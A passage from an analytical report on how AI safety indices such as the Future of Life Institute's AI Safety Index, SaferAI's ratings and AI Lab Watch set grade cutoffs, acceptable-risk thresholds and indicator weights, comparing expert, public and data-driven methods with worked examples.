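Two of the institute's main findings depend on these letter grades. One is that no company scored above a C+, which also depends on including the Existential Safety domain. The other is that inadequate safety is a global problem, since one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only the European company would fail. The broader finding would still hold, because a D− is not a sign of adequate safety, but the institute could no longer point to a failing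 company in each region.

The rule also affects whether a company appears to have improved or declined. OpenAI has a downward arrow because it fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing the C+ by 0.02. If five reviewers graded a domain, any one of them could have closed that gap by giving OpenAI a B instead of a C.

Either way of rounding is defensible. Rounding to the nearest value gives the letter that best summarises the score. Rounding down makes each grade a standard that a company must meet in full, which is sensible if falsely reassuring readers is worse than being harsh on a company. Which error is worse is a value judgement, and a publisher should make it before seeing the scores. The institute prints the scores, so readers can apply the other rule themselves.

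A bigger problem is that the cutoff for an F, 0.7, comes from the way American schools and universities count grade points and has no connection to safety. The reviewers' grading scales had absolute standards, so their idea of adequate safety does influence the scores, but nobody outside the panel helped decide what a company must do to pass.

### Pass marks for American pupils

Test publishers often set pass marks with the Angoff method, which William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service described in 1971. Panelists imagine a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, and estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose a panelist puts the chances on three questions at 90, 60 and 30 percent. The borderline candidate would then get 1.8 of the three right on average, so this panelist's pass mark is 60 percent. The organisers average all the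 panelists' pass marks. In many versions, panelists revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how real candidates did.

In the early 1990s the United States used a version of this method for its National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what pupils across the country know. There were three levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, and panels estimated how pupils on the borderline of each level would do. About 70 percent of the panelists were teachers and other educators, and about 30 percent were members of the public. The panels only made recommendations, and the assessment's governing board made the final decision.

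A National Academies committee called the procedure "fundamentally flawed" in *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999). It argued that panelists found the task confusing, judged inconsistently across different types of question, and produced results that were implausible given other evidence of what pupils could do. Ronald Hambleton and other testing specialists replied in 2000 that the committee had read the research selectively and that the evidence did not support such a harsh verdict. Some of them had advised on the assessment, so they knew the procedure well but also had a stake in it. In 2017, a later National Academies committee found that the original procedure was in line with the practice of its time, but wanted the levels to keep their official "trial" status until there was better evidence that they were valid.

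The dispute was more about the task than about who performed it. If people can't reliably estimate a borderline pupil's chance of answering a hard question correctly, replacing the lay panelists with more teachers won't solve the problem.

The task would be even harder when grading AI companies. A teacher has met many borderline pupils, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and there is no agreed example of one that is barely safe enough. Panelists would have to imagine such a company and then guess how it would score on bug bounties.

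### Household budgets and necessities

For the UK's Minimum Income Standard, groups of members of the public discuss what a household needs for an acceptable standard of living, rather than being asked for a number. Those needs include being able to take part in society as well as food, clothes and shelter. Pensioners discuss the budget for pensioners, and parents discuss the budget for families with children. Researchers at Loughborough University first published the standard in 2008, with funding from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

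The groups go through the budget item by item and try to agree on what belongs in it. Experts check details such as whether the food makes up a healthy diet and how much fuel it takes to heat the home. Further groups review the lists and try to resolve disagreements. The researchers then price everything, and the total becomes the cutoff.

This division of labour is useful because a nutritionist can point out that a menu lacks iron but has no special authority on whether a child needs a birthday party. The group also debates the items before they are priced, which makes it harder for a member to steer the total towards a figure they already favour. But the groups are small, and a few confident speakers can influence what looks like a consensus.

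Consensual poverty measures instead use a survey to decide what counts as a necessity. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley developed the approach for a British survey in 1983 and described it in *Poor Britain* (1985). Respondents sorted a list of items and activities into necessities and things that are merely desirable. An item counted as a necessity if more than half of respondents called it one. Mack and Lansley counted people as poor if they lacked three or more necessities because they could not afford them.

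The public chose the necessities, but the researchers wrote the list and set both cutoffs, "more than half" and "three or more". Public standards also change. In a British survey in 2012, after the financial crisis, people regarded fewer things as necessities than in 1999. A shift like this may be appropriate for a measure of poverty relative to the society people live in. In AI, it would be more worrying if people came to accept a dangerous practice simply because every company had adopted it.

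Each method could be adapted for an index, with a different division of work:

| Method | What lay people would decide | What experts or staff would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff method | What share of the points a barely acceptable company would earn on each indicator | The indicators, each company's score and usually the final cutoff |
| Minimum Income Standard | Which practices a company must have, item by item | Whether those practices work, and what evidence shows that a company has them |
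| Consensual measure | Which practices on a list are necessities, by majority | The list, the size of the majority and how many gaps mean a fail |

A survey is the cheapest of the three, but it may not separate essential practices from useful ones. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that nine in ten Australians said their trust in AI would increase with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. If nearly every practice on a list gets a large majority, a majority rule would classify them all as essential. The budget method looks more promising, because a group can ask what a practice would achieve and hear from specialists before deciding whether a company could do without it.

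### How experts rate the public's role in AI thresholds

Thresholds for AI systems have much higher stakes than letter grades, and experts are cautious about letting the public influence them. The best evidence is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 166 who took part could skip statements, and about 125 answered the questions on who should provide input.

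The experts rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of stakeholders (1.08), which the survey described as including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. When asked whose input thresholds should draw on, they gave these average ratings:

- academic and research institutions: 1.43
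- civil society organisations: 1.28
- intergovernmental organisations: 1.19
- AI companies: 1.12
- the people most affected by the risks: 1.04
- the public: 0.66

The public came last, although its rating was still on the side of agreement. Companies ranked far above it, which is odd because the same experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey). Some participants thought lay people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

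Schuett and colleagues also asked experts how to justify a risk threshold. The experts mildly favoured expert opinion (0.63), existing thresholds in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about "people's revealed preferences" (−0.02), meaning the risks that people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. A chart in the study labels this option "people's preferences", which is easy to misread. A driver chooses to make the trip, benefits from it and has some control over the danger, but a person put at risk by someone else's AI system may have no choice, benefit or control. An expert could therefore reject the comparison with driving and still want to ask people what risks they would accept.

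The survey's list of possible justifications included asking experts what level of risk they consider acceptable, but not asking the public. The low rating for revealed preferences is therefore not evidence that experts oppose asking the public about acceptable risk, and the 0.66 for public input suggests mild support for some kind of public involvement.

Alongside the survey, the OECD ran an open consultation, which it announced in a blog post and promoted by email and on LinkedIn. It drew 45 participants, who had to log in to comment. The first question was which publications on AI risk thresholds they had found useful, and they named 79 resources. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, as well as Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had each written one of the three most frequently cited papers. As in other open consultations, the people who came forward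 already followed the subject, so the OECD got informed comments but learned little about what anyone else thinks.

### How much risk Australians would accept

The Australian survey asked the public directly, and 94 percent of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

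Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Noetel, who argues for regulation specific to AI, claims that AI development is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation. His figures for flying are a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. For AI, he cites forecasters who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 percent. These numbers are in different units, and the result depends on which ones a reader compares. New calculations with the 2 percent estimate give three answers:

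- Dividing 2 percent by the risk per flight makes AI 600,000 times riskier, but this compares 74 years of AI with a single flight.
- Spreading the 2 percent evenly over 74 years gives about 0.027 percent a year, or roughly 8,000 times the risk of one flight. This still compares a year with a flight, and a catastrophe with one passenger's death.
- Comparing expected deaths per year, 4,000 times aviation's 150 would be 600,000. That matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carries about 330 people.

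Only the last comparison uses the same unit on both sides, and it is probably the one behind the claim. But it requires a death toll, which Noetel's article does not give. An average of 600,000 deaths a year, with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe over 74 years, implies that the catastrophe would kill about 2.2 billion people. If it killed a tenth of humanity instead, AI would be about 1,500 times as deadly as aviation.

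AI therefore falls far short of aviation's safety if the forecasts are even roughly right, but the figure of 4,000 is not a measurement. The picture of daily crashes is also misleading about the present, because it spreads the deaths from one possible future disaster over every day until 2100.

The survey's answers do not translate easily into a risk threshold. By the same method, and with the same assumed death toll, the 0.5 percent risk that remains after a 10-year delay would still be about 1,000 times as deadly as aviation. People who support the delay do not necessarily think 0.5 percent is acceptable, since they may just prefer it to 5 percent. The people who wanted aviation-level safety may have been thinking that planes rarely crash, without any number in mind. A threshold also needs a unit. Aviation risk can be measured per flight, but an AI threshold could apply to a year, a model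 release or a company, and each choice gives a different standard.

The survey is good evidence that Australians want much less risk than forecasters expect, and that many would wait for lower risk. To get a numerical cutoff from them, an index publisher would have to show them what different levels of risk mean over the same period and check whether their answers are consistent.

### Expert proposals for intolerable risk

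Experts have also had trouble choosing a number. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. The EU and 27 countries announced there that they would also work on thresholds.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers and governments to set thresholds by estimating how likely and how severe each harm is, comparing a model's effect with what people could do without it, and leaving a margin of safety for what the estimates miss. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, through deliberation among many stakeholders. The paper states that it does not draw explicit red lines for intolerable outcomes.

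Their definition of intolerable risk shows why specialists can't set the cutoffs alone. It includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, but also "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". An expert may be able to predict that AI companions will change how people form friendships, but whether that change is unwelcome depends on the people whose friendships are affected.

Outside comment has already changed the proposal. An early draft limited intolerable risks to malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After holding a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, Raman and colleagues widened the scope to include harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They attribute the change to the workshops and to recent policy developments. But most participants were professionals in the field, so this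 is evidence for consulting stakeholders and not for consulting the general public.

Other experts judge AI against the standards of older industries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer a survey in several rounds and see a summary of each other's views. According to UQ News (2026), the experts thought five of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, even if pragmatic precautions were adopted over the next five years. Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, a research group, said the nuclear power or aviation industry would treat risks at that level as intolerable.

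That is surely true, but the thresholds of those industries may not suit AI. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mildly agreed with using thresholds from other industries (0.61), and agreed a little more that such thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). An aviation regulator can rely on decades of flights and accident reports, whereas a 10 percent estimate for a disaster that has never happened is an expert's judgement, and a different panel might give a very different estimate.

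"Catastrophic" is itself a category with a cutoff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* raised its cutoff for catastrophic financial harm to $100 billion because this fitted experts' intuitions better, even though it left a gap in the scale around $50 billion. Lay people might have different intuitions about how large a catastrophic loss has to be, or might care more about who bears it. With a lower cutoff, more outcomes would count as catastrophic even if AI systems behaved the same.

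### Separating acceptable risk from the evidence for it

Every safety cutoff combines a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable with a technical judgement about which test result indicates that risk. Existing rules often express both as a single number. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, while a US executive order, since rescinded, applied requirements above 10²⁶. We can't tell from the figure alone whether someone who prefers the American threshold is willing to accept more risk or thinks models of that size are less dangerous than the EU does.

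*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a two-stage process. First, a public process determines δ, the acceptable failure rate for a type of AI system. Engineers can't make this choice, and companies should not be able to certify it for themselves. Technical standards then translate δ into requirements that regulators can enforce. The paper calls for "structured public deliberation" on the rate, but the precedents it uses are the expert processes that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion standard and the tolerances for approving medicines. Following them would let a wider group of experts decide, but would not necessarily involve the public.

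A simple example shows how the two stages fit together. Suppose the public accepts one failure in 1,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly that high, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests would be

(1 − δ)ⁿ = 0.999ⁿ

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a less than 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. So 3,000 tests without a failure would give engineers reasonable grounds to say that a system meets a standard of at most one failure in 1,000 uses, provided that the tests resemble real use. For a standard of one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests.

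Even the technical step contains a value judgement. The 5 percent is the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is right at the limit, and someone has to decide whether that chance is low enough. If the public wanted 1 percent, the engineers would need about 4,600 tests instead of 3,000. A panel that chooses only δ would leave this decision to the engineers, perhaps without knowing it was doing so.

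Repeated testing works for mistakes such as a wrong medical recommendation, but nobody can run a model 3,000 times to see how often it helps to cause a pandemic. For catastrophes, analysts have to build a chain of estimates. Suppose the public accepts an added risk of one in 10,000 per year that a model helps someone to carry out a deadly biological attack. If analysts expect ten groups to attempt one each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. If they expect a hundred groups, the limit is one in a million. No experiment could measure such a small difference directly, so analysts would test whether the model helps people with particular steps, then estimate how much that help raises the chance of a successful attack.

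The number of groups and the effect of the model are factual questions that specialists should answer. But their answers are uncertain enough to move the cutoff by a factor of ten or more, even when everybody agrees on the acceptable risk. Experts in the threshold survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). They were evenly balanced on whether this unreliability is a reason not to use risk thresholds as a strict rule for blocking a release (0.00).

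An index publisher could still use a public risk threshold by asking a citizen panel how much risk of each kind of harm is acceptable and how sure the panel wants to be that a company stays within those limits. Specialists would then say what evidence a company needs to provide, and reviewers would grade the company on that evidence. Perhaps no company can yet provide it for the most severe risks. The panel would then have to decide whether a company fails until it shows that its systems are safe enough, or passes until someone shows that they are not.

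## Weights set by experts

After cutoffs turn evidence into scores, weights determine how much each score counts toward the total. Many publishers weight every dimension equally. Others ask experts to choose the weights. The experts can divide a fixed number of points among the dimensions, answer anonymously over several rounds, or compare dimensions two at a time. The main AI safety indices use simpler methods. SaferAI's researchers set the weights for their own ratings, and the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide what matters most within a domain.

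### Equal weights

Equal weighting is the most common scheme in composite indicators, according to Kovacic's *Weighting methods*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Human Development Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index use it. It is easy to explain and suits a publisher who has no evidence that one part matters more than another, or whose advisers can't agree.

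Giving the domains of the AI Safety Index equal weights is still a choice of weights, and it makes an indicator count for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in Governance and Accountability makes up 4.2 percent of the total, and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1.7 percent.

The institute could instead weight all 37 indicators equally, at 2.7 percent each. Information Sharing would then make up 27 percent of the total and Governance and Accountability only 11 percent. A publisher that uses equal weights therefore still has to choose what to weight equally.

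Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence on the result either. The European Skills Index rates countries on how well they develop skills, get people into work, and match workers to suitable jobs. Kovacic shows that when each category has a weight of one third, the scores for matching have a correlation of 0.64 with the total, while the other two have correlations of about 0.8. Raising the weight of matching to 40 percent and lowering the others to 30 percent each gives matching more influence.

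*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Of its six categories, policy counts for 20 percent, as does the readiness of professions such as law and medicine, because Rost thinks action is most directly required in these two. The other four, including research, count for 15 percent each. Someone who believes that good policy depends on good research might reasonably give research the most weight. The choice made little difference to the results, since equal weights would have produced almost the same ranking.

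### Dividing 100 points

In budget allocation, each expert divides a fixed number of points, often 100, among the dimensions, and the organiser averages the answers. An expert who wants to give existential safety more points has to take them from another dimension, so no one can rate everything as very important.

The Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, which compares European cities, used the method with 17 experts from the European Commission, universities and international organisations. They worked in three groups, and Kovacic gives the results:

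| Dimension | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural vibrancy | 40 | 50 | 40 | 43.3 | 40 |
| Creative economy | 35 | 30 | 40 | 35.0 | 40 |
| Enabling environment | 25 | 20 | 20 | 21.7 | 20 |

The final weights match the experts' average weights, rounded to the nearest ten. On average, the experts weighted cultural vibrancy eight points higher than the creative economy, but rounding made the two equal. Because weights can change in this way after experts give them, it makes sense to check for changes before crediting experts with an index's weights.

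Averaging can also hide a disagreement. If half a panel gives a dimension 60 points and the other half gives it 20, its weight will be 40, which nobody chose. In one case, 42 experts from 10 countries allocated points for a tool that measures rural poverty. The Indian experts answered much like those from the rest of the world, but the Chinese experts had very different views on ten of the components, and Kovacic advises caution in averaging such judgements. The Chinese experts may have been thinking of different local conditions, or they may have had different values. Only the first is a matter of expertise, but an average doesn't show which reason applied.

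Kovacic recommends choosing experts with a broad view of the field over specialists in single indicators, and asking them to weigh no more than ten items at once. Such experts would be hard to find for an AI safety index, because few people know both machine learning and whistleblowing law. The Future of Life Institute assigns reviewers the domains they know, which is sensible for grading, but means the institute never asks them how one domain compares with another.

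### Anonymous rounds

In a Delphi process, experts give their weights anonymously and can revise them after seeing the spread of answers and the reasons for them. An expert who gave incident reporting 5 points might learn that the median was 20 because others thought companies repeat the mistakes they hide. The expert can then raise the weight or explain why it should stay low.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. But the answers may converge because someone made a good argument or because people got tired of being the outlier, and the final weights look the same either way. Publishing the weights from the first and last rounds, with the reasons people gave for changing their answers, would help readers judge which had happened.

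### Comparing dimensions two at a time

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process, which replaces the division of points with a series of simpler questions. For each pair of dimensions, an expert says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The organisers of organ allocation in the United States have also put such questions to patients and the public.

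Suppose an AI index has three dimensions: testing, governance and disclosure. An expert judges testing to be 3 times as important as governance, governance 5 times as important as disclosure, and testing 7 times as important as disclosure. (The numbers are from an example by Kovacic.) The organiser enters these answers in a table, with the reverse comparisons as fractions. The organiser then calculates the geometric mean of each row, which is the cube root of the product of its three numbers, and divides it by the sum of the three means to get that dimension's weight.

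| | Testing | Governance | Disclosure | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2.759 | 0.649 |
| Governance | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 1.186 | 0.279 |
| Disclosure | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.306 | 0.072 |

The expert's answers don't quite fit together. If testing is 3 times as important as governance, and governance 5 times as important as disclosure, testing should be 15 times as important as disclosure. The expert said 7. The consistency ratio measures how serious such contradictions are. First, the organiser multiplies each number in a row by the weight of its column, adds up the results and divides by the row's own weight. For testing, using four decimal places, this gives

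(1 × 0.6491 + 3 × 0.2790 + 7 × 0.0719) / 0.6491 ≈ 3.065

The other two rows give the same result, apart from rounding. With perfectly consistent answers the result would be exactly 3, the number of dimensions. The consistency index is the excess over 3, divided by the number of dimensions minus one:

(3.065 − 3) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.0325

The organiser divides this by 0.58, the average consistency index for three dimensions when the answers are random. The result, called the consistency ratio, is about 0.056. The usual limit is 0.1, so the organiser would accept the answers. If the expert had instead called testing and disclosure equally important, the ratio would have been about 0.75, and the organiser would have asked the expert to reconsider.

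This check is the method's main advantage over budget allocation, which can't reveal whether an expert is contradicting themselves. But it only tests whether an expert's judgments are consistent with each other. An expert who considers all three dimensions equally important gets a perfect ratio of 0, as does one with coherent but very strange priorities.

The scale also makes some contradictions unavoidable. The expert in the example could not have answered 15, because the scale stops at 9, and even an answer of 9 would have left a consistency ratio of about 0.025. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Three dimensions need three comparisons and six need 15, but comparing all 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index with one another would take 666. An organiser would have to ask experts to compare the domains first and then the indicators within each.

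Experts may also be surprised by the weights their answers imply. Someone who casually says "three times as important" may not have meant to give testing 65 percent of the total and disclosure only 7 percent. The organiser should show experts the resulting weights and let them change their answers.

### A European health index

The EURO-HEALTHY project used a large group of experts to build an index of population health for the regions of the European Union, intended to help policymakers study health inequalities and design ways to reduce them. In *Collaborative development of composite indices from qualitative value judgements*, Bana e Costa, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) describe two phases of work. The first was choosing and organising the indicators, and the second was building the formula that combines them. In each phase, experts and stakeholders from across Europe took part in online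 Delphi rounds, and smaller groups then met in person.

The project elicited weights with MACBETH, a method in which people describe differences in words such as "weak" or "strong" and software helps turn the answers into numbers, so participants didn't have to decide whether something was three or four times as important. They also helped define value functions, which convert a measurement into a score. A value function can reflect the view that raising life expectancy from 70 to 75 is worth more than raising it from 80 to 85.

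In this kind of model, a weight represents the relative value of specific improvements. Experts weighting an AI index could judge whether taking a company from no outside testing to thorough outside testing is worth more than taking it from no whistleblower policy to a good one. This question is clearer than whether testing matters more than whistleblowing, which depends on how much testing and how good a policy people have in mind.

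The large group's judgements went to a core group, which set the final value functions and weights in meetings known as decision conferences. The project then tested how sensitive the model was to these choices. A core group can discuss disagreements that an average would hide, but everyone outside it was only consulted or involved, in the terms of the participation scale. The case shows that an organiser can include many specialists in setting weights, but it provides no evidence about lay people and does not prove that a large group chooses better weights than a small one.

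### SaferAI's weights and public consultation

SaferAI publishes all its weights, so anyone can work out how much a particular practice counts. One criterion asks whether a company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, on how much risk is acceptable. Four weights determine its share of the total:

- Risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four dimensions: 25 percent of the total
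- Setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept: 35 percent of that dimension
- The process for defining the tolerance: 20 percent of that group
- Consulting the public or regulators: 50 percent of that process

The criterion therefore makes up 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.00875, or about 0.9 percent, of a company's score. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would make up 1.5 percent. A policy of pausing development when safeguards are inadequate counts for 3.25 percent, nearly four times as much as consultation.

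Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0 on the criterion. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for saying that it draws on "relevant high-quality research" and information shared in industry forums. This added less than a tenth of a percentage point to its total. Neither practice is public consultation, so no company received credit for consulting the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of the ratings, which used the same weights down to the process for defining the tolerance. All five companies in that version scored 0 on that process.

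The low weight makes sense if the only purpose of consultation is to reduce risk. A company that halts development prevents harm directly, whereas one that consults the public may keep the same risk tolerance. But people also have a claim to be asked about risks that others impose on them, even if their answers change nothing. Someone who takes that claim seriously would give the criterion a higher weight, and more knowledge of risk management would not prove them wrong. A company that went from zero to full marks on the criterion would gain less than one point out of 100, so the rating gives it little reason to start consulting.

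Nobody can do the same calculation for the Future of Life Institute's index. A reviewer can treat public consultation as crucial or ignore it, and nobody outside the institute would know. The institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping their judgements consistent.

Unlike fixed weights, discretion lets reviewers consider how one finding affects another. The institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A fixed formula would add points for the policy and deduct some elsewhere for the enforcement, whereas a reviewer can conclude that the enforcement makes the policy nearly worthless. If reviewers published their weights and any exceptions, readers could see when such judgement had affected a grade.

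### Why the indices disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch (2025) put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who is worried that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025, overall | 21% | 5% |
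| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025, overall | 2.08 (C) | 1.10 (D) |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026, overall | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

Category weights can't explain why AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Its seven categories have weights ranging from 6 percent for planning to 27 percent for risk assessment, and Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in every one, so no set of category weights could put Meta ahead. The same is true of the six domain grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index.

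The weights affect how SaferAI ranks Meta and Google DeepMind because their overall scores are close. Meta leads on three dimensions, while Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment by 27 percent to 20. If SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from 25 to 33 percent and divided the rest equally among the other dimensions, Google DeepMind would narrowly overtake Meta.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch differ mainly in scope. SaferAI rates only what companies promise in their frameworks, and its researchers credit Meta with more explicit commitments to risk modeling and to monitoring systems after release. AI Lab Watch also counts what companies do, such as supporting safety research, a category in which Google DeepMind scores 56 percent and Meta 28 percent. A company with a strong research record and a vaguely worded framework will do better on AI Lab Watch than on SaferAI's ratings, regardless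 of the weights.

Scope is probably not the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain covers the same subject as SaferAI's ratings, so if scope explained everything, Meta should be level with Google DeepMind or slightly ahead there. Both companies got a D+ in the Summer 2025 edition. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+, and by Summer 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C against a C−. The companies revised their frameworks, but the reviewers may also have scored the same text differently or given the indicators different weights, and outsiders can't tell which.

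The other two ratings are also not independent confirmation that Google DeepMind is safer. They agree partly because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as evidence in its Existential Safety domain.

### Whether experts' weights are legitimate

Experts know better than most people which practices reduce risk, but that knowledge isn't enough to compare harms to different people. SaferAI's weights involve such a comparison. Measures to prevent misuse of a released model make up 4.4 percent of a company's score, while measures to prevent loss of control make up 3.75 percent. That split partly depends on whether harm to victims of a cyberattack matters more or less than a small chance of harm to everyone.

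SaferAI could answer that this matters little for its narrow ratings, because all the companies' frameworks deal with severe risks. That is a fair reply, and expert weights may be easier to defend when an index covers similar harms. The reply is less helpful to the Future of Life Institute, whose index also covers privacy, watermarking and military use.

Publishers also choose the experts, and anyone who knows a field can often predict what a candidate will consider important. The Future of Life Institute requires its reviewers to have no conflicts of interest, but says that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. In its profile of one reviewer, David Krueger, the institute credits him with initiating a well-known public statement on AI risk. This qualifies him well to judge companies' plans for existential safety, but it is also a reason to expect him to give such plans more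 weight than a privacy lawyer would.

Financial and professional ties are a more familiar worry. SaferAI rated G42, whose framework it helped to write. Such a tie can be a problem even if the researchers don't favour the company, because people who know what a rating rewards may help the company to write exactly that. For instance, G42 scored 90 percent on having a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, while no other company scored more than 25 percent. This may be because G42 has the best arrangements. SaferAI discloses its role, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how much the tie affected the score. SaferAI could have asked outsiders to score G42, or published G42's score without a rank.

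Defenders of expert weights can point out that publishing the reasoning allows others to challenge it. SaferAI has published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores and suggesting improvements. Most of that reasoning is about how well each company meets a criterion, and there is much less on the weights, such as why consultation gets half the weight in one small group of criteria. Rost's explanation of his weights is short, but it gives critics a specific claim to dispute. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence went further in an earlier comparison, in which 15 researchers scored companies on 42 safety policies. It put the scoring spreadsheet online so readers could enter different scores and see the effect. An index publisher could do the same with weights.

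Naming reviewers also helps, because experts who sign a rating put their reputations behind it. The Future of Life Institute gets only part of this benefit, because it names its panel but no reviewer has to defend a particular grade in public.

Perhaps the best reply is that a private publisher is free to state its own judgement, just as a restaurant critic can decide how much the service should count without polling diners. Kovacic tells index builders that "a composite is your own product", provided they explain the theory behind it and are open about the method. Stein-Perlman is unusually frank about the weights in AI Lab Watch. He calls them "largely judgment calls", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he says he doesn't feel great about the numbers but thinks they are much better than nothing.

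This freedom justifies publishing an opinion, but doesn't oblige anyone else to act on that opinion. If a regulator used SaferAI's score to decide which companies need closer supervision, the researchers' view of what matters would affect people who never agreed to it and can't consult another critic instead. The regulator would then have to justify the weights itself, and could rely on the experts' choice only for the part that depends on expertise.

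## Weights derived from data

A publisher can calculate weights from the scores instead of asking experts for them, so nobody has to judge whether outside testing matters more than whistleblower protection. Principal component analysis favours indicators that vary together across companies. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each company the weights that produce its highest score. Item response models estimate how much each test reveals about an underlying ability. These methods are reproducible, but none uses information about how much harm a practice prevents.

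### Principal component analysis

An analyst first rescales every indicator to an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these rescaled scores that spreads the companies out most. To find it, the analyst chooses the weights that maximise

variance of (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ), where w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ² = 1

Here z₁ to zₙ are the rescaled scores. Without the condition on the squares, the analyst could raise the variance by making every weight bigger.

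Suppose an index has three indicators. Two are safety benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is whistleblower protection, which has no correlation with either benchmark. The variance of the weighted sum is then

w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + 2 × 0.9 × w₁w₂ = 1 + 1.8 × w₁w₂

Only the two benchmarks can raise the variance above 1, so the solution gives each of them a weight of 0.707 and whistleblower protection a weight of zero. The resulting variance is 1.9, compared with 1.6 for equal weights. Rescaled to sum to 100 percent, the weights are 50, 50 and 0.

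Whistleblower protection would get a weight of zero even if it had prevented every disaster so far, because the formula uses only correlations among the indicators. The analyst could also keep the second component, which here consists of whistleblower protection alone. But someone would then have to decide how much each component counts, which the method was supposed to determine.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) report in *Ratings and rankings* that few index builders weight indicators this way, because the weights do not reflect what the index is meant to value and are hard to explain. The Product Market Regulation Index, which rates how much countries' rules restrict competition, used this method before switching to a simpler one.

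A new calculation from the letter grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gives Current Harms a weight of about 14 percent and the other five domains 17 or 18 percent each. Current Harms gets less weight because it has the weakest correlations with the other domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, did much better on it than on any other domain. A person harmed by a chatbot might see the weak correlations as a reason to give Current Harms more weight, because it provides information that the other five don't.

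### Letting each company choose its weights

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting replaces the single set of weights with a separate set for each company. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2007), in *An Introduction to 'Benefit of the Doubt' Composite Indicators*, explain how it works for countries. Applied to a company with grades x₁ to xₙ, the method finds the weights that maximise

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

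under two rules. No weight may be negative, and no company in the index may score above 1 when the analyst applies the same weights to its grades. The weights don't have to add up to 1. The analyst then repeats the calculation for the next company.

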